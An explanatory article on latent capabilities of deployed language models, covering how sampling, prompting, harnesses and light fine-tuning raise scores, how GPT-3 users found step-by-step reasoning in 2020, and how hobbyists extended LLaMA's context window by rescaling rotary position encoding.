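# Latent capabilities of deployed language models and the users who bring them out

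## What a latent capability is and how users bring one out

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large amount of text, usually trains it further to follow instructions, and then releases it as an online service or a file that anyone can download. Most people base their estimate of what the model can do on the developer's own tests and the first scores that outsiders publish. Users have repeatedly shown that estimate to be too low by getting the finished model to solve problems it had failed in the first tests.

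A latent capability is something a model can do without any change to its weights (the billions of numbers set during training) but does not do under the prompts and settings that people tried first. Elicitation means getting a model to perform a task as well as it can. Jailbreaking, where a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, is a separate subject.

### Why one set of weights gives many results

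Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes how a model answers. The model receives the input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A separate rule picks one token, the program adds it to the sequence, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, whatever the user types, and nothing carries over to the next conversation unless the product around the model stores it and puts it back into the input.

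So the result depends on the input and the picking rule as well as the weights. The input matters because the model's probabilities are conditional on that text, and a short text can belong to many kinds of document. Gwern, an essayist who spent June 2020 experimenting with OpenAI's model GPT-3, uses the example of asking how many eyes a horse has. If the model continues the question as a knock-knock joke, the prompt didn't make it clear that a factual answer should follow.

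The picking rule, whose main setting is the temperature, matters just as much. At a temperature of 1, the program draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so a token with a 10% probability comes up one time in ten, even when it is the wrong digit in a sum. At a low temperature, the program nearly always takes the most likely token.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) measured how much of a model's ability the sampling method can hide. It tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download, run and change), on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model solved 49.6% with standard sampling, 69.0% at a lower temperature, and 74.8% with the paper's own sampler, which favours answers that are probable as a whole. This sampler writes a stretch of the answer, goes back to a random point, and rewrites everything after it. It keeps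 or drops the rewrite largely according to the probability the model gives the full text, raised to the fourth power, so an answer twice as probable as another counts sixteen times as much. The sampler uses no training and no answer key, though it generates nearly nine times as many tokens.

The default score here is 49.6%, the model's result with plain prompts and standard settings. The elicited score is 74.8%, the same model's result on the same task after elicitation. The elicitation gap is the difference between them, 25.2 points. Further training on problems of the same kind raised the model's score to 78.5%, so changing only the sampling produced a gain almost nine tenths as large.

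### The means open to users, from cheapest to dearest

Rewording the prompt is free and changes only the input. In OpenAI's own GPT-3 paper, the model scored below chance on a benchmark that involves judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Better prompts raised the score above 70%, according to Gwern. Even the answer format can determine the result. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) first found a 3.0-point deficit on commonsense questions, present in all twelve of the study's fine-tuned models. When the researchers repeated the same 300 questions and asked for only a letter, the deficit became a 1.7-point lead, and they withdrew the finding. But no wording works well in every case. In the same study, the letter-only format lowered the original model's logic score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

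A user can also put worked examples into the prompt. This still changes only the input, but the examples take up some of the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, reports that longer worked solutions generally raised scores on MATH-500. On harder problems the developers dropped the examples, because they can limit the model's reasoning to the length of the samples. Examples can also make a model perform worse for simpler reasons. GPT-3 did worse at translating from French with OpenAI's ten examples than with a bare "French:" and "English:" layout, apparently because it treated the examples as a story to continue.

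Asking for intermediate steps also changes the output. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and a problem with many dependent stages may need more than that. If the model writes out its intermediate reasoning before answering, which is called a chain of thought, each result becomes part of the input for the next stage. This makes the answer longer.

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Master Key Hypothesis*, found evidence that the ability to reason step by step can sit unused in a model. They recorded a 14-billion-parameter model's internal activity with and without a prompt for step-by-step reasoning and took the difference. They then translated that difference into the internal coordinates of a related 7-billion-parameter model and added it to the smaller model's activity as it answered. The smaller model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from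 8.0% to 20.1%, although its weights were unchanged and its prompt didn't ask for steps. Few users would do this, but the experiment makes it hard to argue that the skill came from the wording of a prompt.

Sampling many answers and choosing one requires no change to the prompt or weights, but it multiplies the compute used. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 2%, a hundred attempts give about an 87% chance. Picking out the right answer then takes a verifier, which is any quick and reliable check, such as a test case or a proof checker. Without one, the user must use a weaker method, such as choosing the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability.

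A harness takes more work to build. It is the program that feeds a model observations, keeps its memory, runs its tools and calls it again. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness leaves the model's weights fixed but can change almost all of its input. In *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to find the 15 memos in a packet of 700 that contradicted the rest. Given the whole packet at once, the model found the exact set in 44% of trials. With a simple harness that let it search files and run scripts, it succeeded in every trial. But the same harness cut its accuracy from 58% to 42% on another task, which was to find the five people in a large set of documents who met several conditions.

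Studies disagree about how much harnesses matter in general. In *Self-Harness* (2026), editing only the harness raised GLM-5's score from 44.4% to 85.0% on a benchmark of app-based chores. Scores also rose on a second set of tasks, whose failures had not guided the edits, though this set was not wholly independent because the procedure also used it to screen out harmful edits. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.923 in one harness and 0.698 in another. But in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models through three widely used coding harnesses, then repeated the same combinations with nothing changed. On the hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as repeating the run. There were exceptions, including a 14-point lead for one harness with one model, but no harness was best throughout.

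These results can be reconciled because Liu and Han compared three mature products with each other, whereas the largest gains elsewhere start from no harness or a poor one. Liu and Han also cite an earlier study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. The first competent harness probably brings most of the improvement, and gains from later refinements are hard to distinguish from chance without a rerun.

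Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's weights, usually with little data. It is the most expensive of these methods and requires access to the weights or a service that offers such training. It strains the definition of a latent capability because it changes the weights. The argument for counting light fine-tuning as elicitation is that the change can be very small. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained just 13 numbers, totaling 26 bytes, which control a fixed pattern of adjustments across a model of 7.6 billion parameters. This raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 76% to 91%. Twenty-six bytes are too few to store the arithmetic needed for these problems, so the model must already have had the skill.

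That result depended on reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers; training on worked solutions with the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. The size of the gain also depends on the starting score. Another table in the paper, which takes its starting scores from a different group's tests, lists the untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K, leaving a gain of under four points. Across six mathematics benchmarks in that table, the average still rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. A default score depends on the prompts and settings used to measure it, and careless choices make any later elicitation look more impressive.

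### What a success proves and what a failure does not

When people posted GPT-3's mistakes in 2020 as proof of what language models could never do, Gwern answered under the heading "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". A success proves a capability, because the model must have had some way to produce the answer, but a failure may be due to a poor prompt, too few examples or too high a temperature. For example, the critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis collected questions that GPT-3 seemed unable to answer, but they had tested them through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game built on an altered version of the model. When Douglas Summers-Stay gave the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, it solved half of them.

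Philosophers make a similar distinction between competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is displaying it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts the view that a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", though it is unclear what trying means for a program. Balasubramanian and colleagues include reliability in their formal definition, which requires that the average score over a range of questions and a range of prompts be significantly above some baseline and remain so when the wording changes slightly. Gwern asks instead whether *any* prompt works, which replaces the average over prompts with the maximum. A latent capability passes Gwern's test but may well fail Balasubramanian's. The maximum is the better guide for anyone worried about what users will do, since one person who finds a working prompt can post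 it for everyone.

Luck can inflate the maximum. On a question with four options, random guessing gets at least one right answer in ten attempts about 94% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore counts a problem as within a model's capability only if the probability of success exceeds a set threshold. A right answer can also come from outside the model. Liu and Han allowed web access in early runs, and in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the model fetched the published fix for the bug it was supposed to repair. So Gwern's claim about successes holds only if those successes recur on fresh questions and no person or website supplied the answer.

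His claim about failures also needs a small correction. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) concedes in a footnote that failing to find a capability is some evidence that it is absent. If a hundred varied and competent attempts all fail, anyone should be less confident that the capability exists. Some failures are stronger evidence than others. On parity problems, where the answer is 0 or 1, Gwern found that GPT-3's probabilities stayed at almost exactly fifty-fifty however many examples he added, with no sign of learning. But as Apollo Research point out, testers have no principled way to measure how hard they tried, or to turn failures into an upper limit on what the model can do. They also don't know beforehand which capabilities a model has, except in experiments where researchers hide one on purpose.

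Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, uses the term "evals gap" for a wider problem, in which the quality and quantity of evaluations needed for rigorous safety claims could outpace what is available. An elicitation gap is instead a difference between two scores on a single test, so it can be large even where good tests are plentiful.

### What a crowd adds

Before release, a small number of evaluators have limited time with a model. After release, many people try it without central direction, for fun, prizes, reputation or practical use. Dario Amodei, a former vice president of research at OpenAI, said of GPT-3 that a model has to reach a million people before its makers discover some of what it can do. According to a news report quoted in Matuschak's *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*, OpenAI learned from a user's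 tweet that GPT-3 could build websites in JavaScript.

The formula for repeated sampling roughly shows why a working prompt is more likely to be found when more people try. If each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding one, a group of ten testers will succeed about 1% of the time and a group of ten thousand users almost always. Real users copy one another, so their attempts are far from independent, but they also bring problems and habits that no test team would think of.

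Such episodes can be compared on three measures: the time from the model's release to the first public demonstration, the size of the gain, and how much of the gain is due to the model. The gain can be measured as an elicitation gap, preferably on held-out tasks, which the people improving the prompt or harness could not see while they worked. The model's share is the hardest to determine. Lin cites GeneGPT, a system that connected an OpenAI model to public genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a benchmark where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The databases supplied the facts, while the model worked out what to query and how to use the results. Separating a latent capability from an added one requires further tests, such as giving the same tools to a weaker model. Across many benchmarks, the choice of model matters more than the choice of harness. *Harbor Adapters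 and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports a statistical analysis in which the spread between models was 5.2 times the spread between harnesses. That is an average over systems, however, and a single celebrated result can owe far more to the person who built the harness.

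## GPT-3 players find step-by-step reasoning, 2020

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 and in June let selected users try it through an online interface. Other people used the model through AI Dungeon, a game that the Utah startup Latitude had launched in December 2019. The player types what a character does or says, and a language model writes what happens next. OpenAI gave Latitude early access to its stronger commercial model in the summer of 2020, according to WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*. From then on, players who chose the game's "Dragon" setting were using a version of GPT-3.

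The game was a poor place to test a model. Gwern lists the handicaps: Latitude had fine-tuned the model on text adventures, the game gave it only about the last thousand tokens of the story, and the first reply to a custom prompt always came from the older GPT-2, to stop people using the game as a back door to GPT-3. Players also couldn't generate several answers and keep the most probable one, as users of OpenAI's interface could.

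The GPT-3 paper had reported that the model failed at most multiplication. Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* describes how players and early users of the interface found a way round this in July 2020. They set up a fictional conversation and asked a character to work through the problem one step at a time. GPT-3 could then solve problems that it got wrong when asked directly. In one demonstration the character was Holo, a wolf-girl from an anime series, and users also got her to guess an answer and check it. Players on the anonymous message board 4chan were among the first to see that this step-by-step approach worked, according to Lara Translate's *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, which summarises an April 2026 article from The Atlantic. One of them thought it made sense that a program based on human language would answer better when people talked to it like a person.

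Zach Robertson, then a young computer enthusiast and now a doctoral student at Stanford, got GPT-3 to explain how to add up a list of numbers recursively, by adding the first number to the sum of the rest. He then used one AI Dungeon session to return the first number and another to keep the running total. A full run needed two retries, and the model had trouble with larger additions. Robertson wrote that he had almost quit several times. One reader pasted in a similar question and got a muddled reply. Another suspected that the most impressive examples would be those where the human's share of the work was hardest to see.

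That suspicion was reasonable, because in a coached conversation the person can choose the next step and correct the model when it goes wrong. The July posts showed that GPT-3 could do the small steps and use earlier results, but left it unclear whether the model could plan the steps by itself. By 2021 users were also trying a general instruction, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." Given f(x) = x·x and asked for f(f(3)), GPT-3 split the problem up but answered 27 instead of 81.

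### Why written steps help

Writing out steps lets a model get around the limited computation it does for each token. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) proposed giving models a "scratchpad", a stretch of text for intermediate results. To add 29 and 57, the model adds 9 and 7, writes 6 and carries 1. It then adds 2, 5 and the carried 1 to get 8, and gives the answer 86. Each step is a small sum, and the text serves as working memory for the carried digit. Nye and colleagues also suggest that writing a result down commits the model to a definite digit, which should keep small internal errors from building up.

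Gwern speculates that models didn't do this unprompted because people seldom write out all their working in the text that models learn to imitate, so the most likely continuation of a question is an immediate answer. But characters in fiction often explain things aloud, which may be why players found the trick in a game.

He also offers a toy model of the gain. Suppose a calculation has *n* steps, the model gets each one right with probability *P*, and any mistake ruins everything after it. The chance of a correct answer is then *P*^*n*. For five steps:

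- at *P* = 0.90, the chance is 0.90^5 ≈ 0.59;
- at *P* = 0.99, the chance is 0.99^5 ≈ 0.95.

On this account, spelling out the steps raises *P* because each subtask is easier and more specific than the whole problem. Getting the same improvement with a plain prompt might take a model of more than ten times the scale. The formula also suggests that small models benefit so little because they make too many mistakes on each step. And it implies that written steps only postpone failure. The chance of success drops below one half at seven steps when *P* = 0.90, and at 69 steps when *P* = 0.99.

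The toy model assumes that all steps are equally hard, that errors are independent, and that the language model never goes back to fix an error. Holo's guessing and checking violates the last assumption. *P* probably also falls as the text gets longer. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that scratchpads grow with the computation and can become hard to use reliably over long sequences.

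A larger omission from the formula is the choice of steps. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) examines 50 wrong solutions by Google's model LaMDA to school word problems. In 46% of them, the reasoning was almost right, with a calculator error, a mixed-up symbol or one missing step. Those are the failures that *P*^*n* describes. The other 54% had major errors of understanding or coherence, which perfect arithmetic wouldn't have corrected. The paper also examines 50 solutions with correct answers, two of which reached the answer by coincidence, which the formula rules out.

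Wei and colleagues tested the working-memory explanation by changing what the model wrote. When the model wrote a row of dots as long as the required equation, it did about as well as with a plain prompt, so extra tokens alone weren't enough. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help, which counts against the idea that the worked examples only helped the model recall relevant knowledge. Writing only an equation helped on problems of one or two steps but did little on the harder word problems of GSM8K. The gain came from useful intermediate text that the model could read before it answered.

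According to Lara Translate's summary, The Atlantic's article is more sceptical and argues that the steps add context that steers the model, which imitates worked solutions it has read and doesn't really reason. The point about context is hardly a rival explanation, because the context a model writes for itself serves as its working memory. Whether this process counts as reasoning is still debated, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science as "far from settled". For estimating what a model can do, the number of right answers matters more than whether its process is called reasoning.

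### From a game to the research papers

According to Gwern, GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed the discovery widely, and the volunteer research group EleutherAI later found the same thing, followed by several academic teams. The scratchpad paper came out at the end of November 2021. In most of its experiments, Nye and colleagues trained models to write out intermediate steps in a scratchpad, but they also tested a 137-billion-parameter model with prompting alone. With four examples in the prompt, the model evaluated 8.8% of polynomials correctly when answering directly and 20.1% when using a scratchpad.

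On predicting the output of small Python programs, the score rose from 11% to 26.5%, but the second figure depended on a change in the scoring. The original rule required the label "output", and the model kept labelling its final value "v0", so it would have scored roughly zero. After fine-tuning on only 374 tasks, the model that used a scratchpad to trace each line did worse on programs written by people (5% right) than the one that answered directly (10%).

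In January 2022, Wei and colleagues gave the method its usual name, chain-of-thought prompting. They put eight worked solutions into the prompt and did not change the model's weights. Accuracy on GSM8K more than doubled for the largest GPT-3 model and for the largest PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters that was added in a later version of the paper. PaLM surpassed a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned for GSM8K problems and paired with a verifier. Only models with around 100 billion parameters or more benefited. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with plain prompts. On problems that needed a single step, the change was tiny or negative.

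A lucky choice of examples could have produced such a result. Wei and colleagues cite an earlier finding that reordering the examples in a prompt can raise GPT-3's accuracy on one benchmark from 54.3% to 93.4%. So they had three people write their own solutions and drew others at random from an existing dataset. Every version beat the plain prompt by a wide margin.

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, May 2022) removed the examples from the prompt. Adding "Let's think step by step" before each answer significantly raised scores on tests of arithmetic, symbol manipulation and logic. Since one fixed sentence can't contain a plan for every problem, the model had to supply the steps. This is much stronger evidence that the capability belonged to the model than a conversation in which a user coached it.

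| Event | Date | Months after GPT-3's announcement | Months after the players' discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players and early users get GPT-3 to work step by step | July 2020 | 2 | 0 |
| Nye and colleagues publish scratchpads | November 2021 | 18 | 16 |
| Wei and colleagues publish chain-of-thought prompting | January 2022 | 20 | 18 |
| Kojima publishes "Let's think step by step" | May 2022 | 24 | 22 |
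| OpenAI releases o1, trained to reason in steps | September 2024 | 52 | 50 |

These papers don't show how much people had underestimated GPT-3 in July 2020. The largest GPT model that Wei and colleagues tested was text-davinci-002, a later version that they presumed OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. The players had used an earlier version and posted conversations rather than benchmark scores. The delay before their discovery is therefore easy to state, but there is no figure for the elicitation gap.

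Developers then built the technique into the models. Gwern writes that training on written-out reasoning had become standard by 2023. OpenAI took this further with o1, as did the Chinese company DeepSeek with R1 in January 2025. Both used reinforcement learning, which favours whatever steps lead to correct answers. By the end of 2025, most new language models were reasoning models like these, which reason step by step without a prompt to do so. A model's score without that prompt now includes most of the gain the prompt used to provide. ARC Prize, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, expects developers to build good harness ideas into the models in the same way.

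Models still need the written steps, however. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a list of writings on the subject, includes a 2026 paper by Woodruff and colleagues on how well frontier models perform without them. According to the directory's note on the result, the models succeed half the time on problems about three minutes long.

### The dispute over credit

*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) credits Wei and colleagues' paper with first proposing chain-of-thought prompting. Gwern instead credits the players and early interface users of July 2020. So does Reisner's article in The Atlantic, under a headline about 4chan gamers "accidentally" inventing AI reasoning.

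The players clearly found step-by-step reasoning before the papers on GPT-3 and its successors reported it. The idea of having a model write intermediate steps is older than GPT-3, so it is too strong to say the players invented it. Wei and colleagues cite a 2017 study that trained models from scratch to do it. The players found that a general-purpose model would do it when prompted, without specific training.

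It is harder to settle whether later researchers learned this from the players. Sceptics argue that anyone who wants a model to do mathematics would try having it show its working, and that people inside the labs had discussed the idea many times. They think the method became popular around the time of PaLM because models had become good enough to use it, so its slow spread from the players barely delayed the field. Others reply that many groups began fine-tuning models on written reasoning once the idea was public, and that an earlier start would have made models more useful and attracted investment sooner.

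The sceptics have the better case on influence. The players came first, but that doesn't show that the academics learned from them, and Gwern himself says the academics "rediscovered" the technique. Robertson's result doesn't seem to have been famous either. According to Lara Translate, his post had been forgotten until someone pointed it out to him, and he seems to remember little about the discovery.

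The claim that the technique had to wait for stronger models is less convincing, because Wei and colleagues found gains starting at around 100 billion parameters and GPT-3 already had 175 billion. Players got the technique to work on GPT-3 in July 2020, though it took patience and coaching, but they didn't measure its effect. A tester who read their posts and ran the same problems with and without written steps could have corrected the public estimate of GPT-3's arithmetic more than a year before the first paper.

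### What OpenAI learned from its users

GPT-3 surprised its users that summer with code as well as arithmetic. Sharif Shameem, an early user, found that it could turn a plain description into JSX, a mixture of JavaScript and page layout used for building websites. In Gwern's example, the request is for five buttons, each with a random colour and a number from 1 to 10. The code often worked or needed only minor fixes. A commenter on the discussion site MetaFilter mentioned the finding on July 15 in the thread *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), less than two months after OpenAI announced the model.

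This discovery was probably behind Dario Amodei's remark about models having to reach a million people. According to the news report that Matuschak quotes, OpenAI had already noticed some unexpected abilities during training, such as speaking Italian and writing Python. But people discovered GPT-3's ability to make websites only after its release.

The two discoveries exposed different gaps in OpenAI's knowledge. Its researchers had tested arithmetic and recorded a failure, which better prompting partly overturned. They apparently hadn't tried websites at all, and a plain request was enough to bring out that ability. More careful prompting during testing would have helped with the arithmetic, but it can't reveal an ability that nobody thinks to test.

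Matuschak also cites Samuel Bowman's *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) for the point that people discovered chain-of-thought reasoning long after GPT-3's development. Players found it two months after the model was announced, and the first paper on it appeared a year and a half after the announcement. The model was already in use both times. Amodei worried that the same could happen with a dangerous skill, and that he could make a model very good at cyberattacks without knowing it.

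## Hobbyists lengthen the context window of LLaMA, 2023

GPT-3's users could change only the text they sent to the model, but people who ran Meta's LLaMA on their own computers could also change how it worked internally. In the summer of 2023, some of them got LLaMA to handle texts four times as long as those it was trained on.

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. The technical paper, *LLaMA* (2023), reports that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of its size. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the licence ruled out commercial use, and researchers had to apply for access case by case. Within days the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and anyone with a powerful enough computer could run it without asking Meta. Two US senators complained about the leak in a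 letter to Mark Zuckerberg, which Senator Josh Hawley's office published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023).

LLaMA's context window was 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words, so the beginning of a long conversation or story soon dropped out of the input. The limit came from the way the model represents word order.

### How LLaMA keeps track of positions

LLaMA is a transformer, a network in which each token draws on earlier tokens through a process called attention. The model computes two lists of numbers for each token, a query and a key. It multiplies one token's query by an earlier token's key, number by number, and adds up the results to get a score, which determines how much the earlier token contributes. This calculation alone would ignore word order, so the model also needs a way to include each token's position.

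Rotary position encoding does this by rotation. It splits a query or key of *d* numbers into *d*/2 pairs and treats each pair as a point on a plane. In LLaMA's 7-billion-parameter version *d* is 128, which makes 64 pairs, numbered from 0 to 63. At position *m*, the model turns pair *i* by the angle

*m* · *b*^(−2*i*/*d*), with *b* = 10,000.

Rotating a query and a key by the same extra angle leaves their score unchanged. The score therefore depends on the distance between the two tokens, not on where they appear in the text.

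The pairs turn at different speeds. Pair 0 turns one radian (57 degrees) per token and completes a turn in just over six tokens. Pair 63 needs about 54,400 tokens for a full turn, so it turns only about 14 degrees over the 2,048-token window. By the same formula, 23 of the 64 pairs never complete a turn within the window.

Those slow pairs cause trouble in longer texts. At position 8,000, pair 63 has turned 53 degrees, far more than it ever did in training. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, a paper from Meta, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) showed that attention scores can become enormous there. They fitted curves of the kind that rotary encoding produces to random points between −1 and 1. The curves stayed small at distances up to 2,048 but could exceed 8,000 beyond that. Attention divides a fixed total among all the tokens, so one enormous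 score can leave almost nothing for the rest. This would explain why LLaMA failed to answer a question at position 3,000 even when the evidence was at position 2,900, only 100 tokens away.

The usual measure of the damage is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among when it predicts the next token. Lower is better. On a set of books, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA had a perplexity of 7.20 with 2,048 tokens of context and over 1,000 with 4,096, which is about as bad as an untrained model's.

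### Dividing the positions or raising the base

A hobbyist called kaiokendev found a simple fix while working on SuperHOT, a fine-tuned add-on to LLaMA for adult content. The fix divides every position by a factor *s* before the rotation. With *s* = 4, position 8,000 becomes position 2,000, which is inside the trained range. Tokens can then have fractional positions such as 1,999.75, but the rotation works for any number.

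kaiokendev's model card, *SuperHOT Prototype 2 w/ 4-8K Context*, is frank about how little testing this involved. The training texts were about 4,000 tokens long, the model held up to about 6,000 in kaiokendev's own trials, and 8,000 was an assumption. Users also had to patch their software so that it scaled the positions by 0.25.

Meta published a paper with the same idea on 27 June 2023, about four months after releasing LLaMA. In it, Chen and colleagues call kaiokendev's blog post concurrent work and write that they learned of it just before publishing. The hobbyist was slightly ahead of Meta, which would have found the method anyway. Meta's researchers also supplied the measurements that SuperHOT lacked, on models of up to 65 billion parameters and windows of up to 32,768 tokens.

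Dividing positions has a cost. Neighbouring tokens used to differ by 57 degrees in the fastest pair, and with *s* = 4 they differ by only 14, which makes it harder for the model to tell which came first. Soon after Meta's paper, a Reddit user called bloc97 posted a way round this, known as "NTK-aware" scaling after the neural tangent kernel, a piece of theory about what networks learn easily. It leaves the positions alone and raises the base from *b* to

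*b* · *s*^(*d*/(*d*−2)).

For *s* = 4 and *d* = 128, the base rises from 10,000 to about 40,900. Pair 0 turns as fast as before, so neighbouring positions stay distinct. Pair 63 turns at exactly a quarter of its former speed, as if its positions had been divided by 4. The pairs in between slow down by intermediate amounts. bloc97 wrote that he derived the formula over a lunch break, that applying it took three lines of code, and that LLaMA needed no fine-tuning to use it.

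The last claim was largely right, but only with a larger *s* than the formula implies. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) compared the methods on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA without any fine-tuning, using long mathematical documents. The lead author, Bowen Peng, appears to be bloc97.

| Method, without fine-tuning | Perplexity at 2,048 tokens | Perplexity at 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
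| Unmodified LLaMA | 4.05 | not reported |
| Positions divided by 4 | 7.09 | 6.18 |
| Base raised for *s* = 4 | 4.27 | above 10 |
| Base raised for *s* = 8 | 4.64 | 4.24 |
| YaRN with *s* = 4 | 4.19 | 3.65 |

The failure at *s* = 4 follows from the formula. Only pair 63 slows by the full factor of 4. Pair 50 slows by a factor of 3, so at position 8,000 it reaches the angle it used to reach at about 2,660, which is outside the trained range. Of the 23 pairs that never complete a turn in training, only pair 63 stays within its trained range at position 8,192, compared with 22 pairs when *s* = 8.

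YaRN, which Peng and colleagues released on 31 August 2023, treats the pairs separately instead of relying on one base. It leaves unchanged any pair that turns more than 32 times in the original window, because these pairs encode only the distance between tokens. It divides positions by *s* for pairs that make less than one turn, and blends the two treatments for the rest. In LLaMA, 17 pairs are unchanged, 23 have their positions divided by *s*, and 24 get the blend. YaRN also multiplies all attention scores by a constant, about 1.3 at *s* = 4, which concentrates attention on the highest-scoring tokens.

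Another user, emozilla, had meanwhile proposed keeping *s* at 1 until the text passes 2,048 tokens, then adjusting it as the text grows. This leaves the model's performance on shorter texts unchanged.

### How much fine-tuning the methods needed

Changing the base doesn't change the weights, because *b* is a constant in the program. By the strict definition, LLaMA therefore had a latent capability to read several thousand tokens beyond its stated limit. Dividing positions without fine-tuning is weaker evidence of a latent capability. In Meta's tests on books, it lowered perplexity at 8,192 tokens from over 1,000 to 16.10. That was still more than twice the 7.20 that the unmodified model achieved with 2,048 tokens, so a user would have done better to discard the earlier text.

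After a little fine-tuning, the extra text started to help. The perplexity was 7.12 after 200 steps and 6.95 after 1,000.

When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA on long texts without changing the positions, its usable window grew only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens after 10,000 steps. When they divided the positions, 200 steps were enough to reach 32,768 tokens. The choice of training text made little difference, and they suggest that the model was adapting to the new positions without acquiring new knowledge. This is a good reason to count the fine-tuned versions as elicitation too.

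Raising the base was less reliable once people began fine-tuning. In Peng and colleagues' results, after 400 steps with *s* = 16, the raised base gave a perplexity of 3.21 at 16,384 tokens, better than the 3.97 from divided positions. But at 32,768 tokens, the length *s* = 16 should have covered, its perplexity rose to 8.49, against 3.57 for divided positions and 2.77 for YaRN. These results don't support the stronger claim, made in one comment in cebtenzzre's *llama* (2023), a discussion thread for the program llama.cpp, that training with bloc97's first method doesn't converge.

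Extending the context window took little computing by a company's standards. Meta's extension of the smallest LLaMA to 16,384 tokens took 640 hours of A100 graphics processor time, and YaRN's extension to 32,768 tokens took 128 hours.

### Accepting a long text and using it well

Low perplexity doesn't prove that a model uses the whole text, because the last few hundred tokens are often enough to predict the next one. Chen and colleagues therefore hid a random five-digit passkey in a long stretch of repeated filler and asked for it at the end. The models with divided positions found it across their full windows, but the standard was lenient, since a distance counted as usable if the model gave the right number in at least two of ten tries. Two correct answers can't be luck with a five-digit number, but a model that only just met this standard would be too unreliable to depend on.

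Perplexity and passkey retrieval can also give conflicting results. Peng and colleagues found that the perplexity of the 13-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, a later Meta model for programming, got worse beyond 100,000 tokens, but the model could still retrieve a passkey at 128,000.

In *Difference between this and the non 8K context*, a forum post about a LLaMA-based model without the SuperHOT add-on, a user reports loading 4,096 tokens without running out of memory. Past about 3,000 tokens, the model began to repeat its earlier replies, especially when asked about something from earlier in the conversation. The longer input fit in memory and caused no software error, but the model could no longer use it.

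bloc97's own demonstration was mixed. He pasted most of Meta's paper, about 6,200 tokens, into a 30-billion-parameter relative of LLaMA and asked questions about it. The model correctly answered that the fine-tuning had taken 1,000 steps. Asked how two mathematical bounds in the paper compared, it produced a meaningless expression where the answer was a factor of about 600. A model of that size might have made the same mistake with a short extract, so the example can't separate weak reading from weak mathematics.

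Longer windows could also make a model worse at short tasks. Meta's 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA scored 76.1% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, before its window was extended, 73.2% with a window of 8,192 tokens, and 64.7% at 32,768. When Peng and colleagues used YaRN to extend LLaMA to 32,768 tokens, its score on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU fell from 35.7% to 30.0%, although they conclude that YaRN has "no downsides". Dividing positions lowered the score to 25.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. On Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, YaRN lowered the score less, by about one to two points for the 7-billion-parameter version and three to four for the 13-billion-parameter one.

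### What access to the weights added

Users of an online service like GPT-3's could not have done any of this, because the rotation happens on the developer's computers. LLaMA's users could edit the rotation and share the result. Someone known as TheBloke published 8,000-token versions of at least 13 families of LLaMA-based models, most of which kaiokendev had no part in. llama.cpp, a free program for running models at home, added one setting for the scale of the positions and another for the base, so a user could try either repair by typing a number.

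Developers adopted the methods almost as quickly. Peng and colleagues report that Meta raised the base to 1 million for Code Llama, and that the Chinese company Alibaba used emozilla's adjustable version in Qwen 7B. Meta used a different name for its change, so it may have reached the idea independently. Rotary encoding itself remains standard. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a core component of modern transformers for language, images and 3D data.

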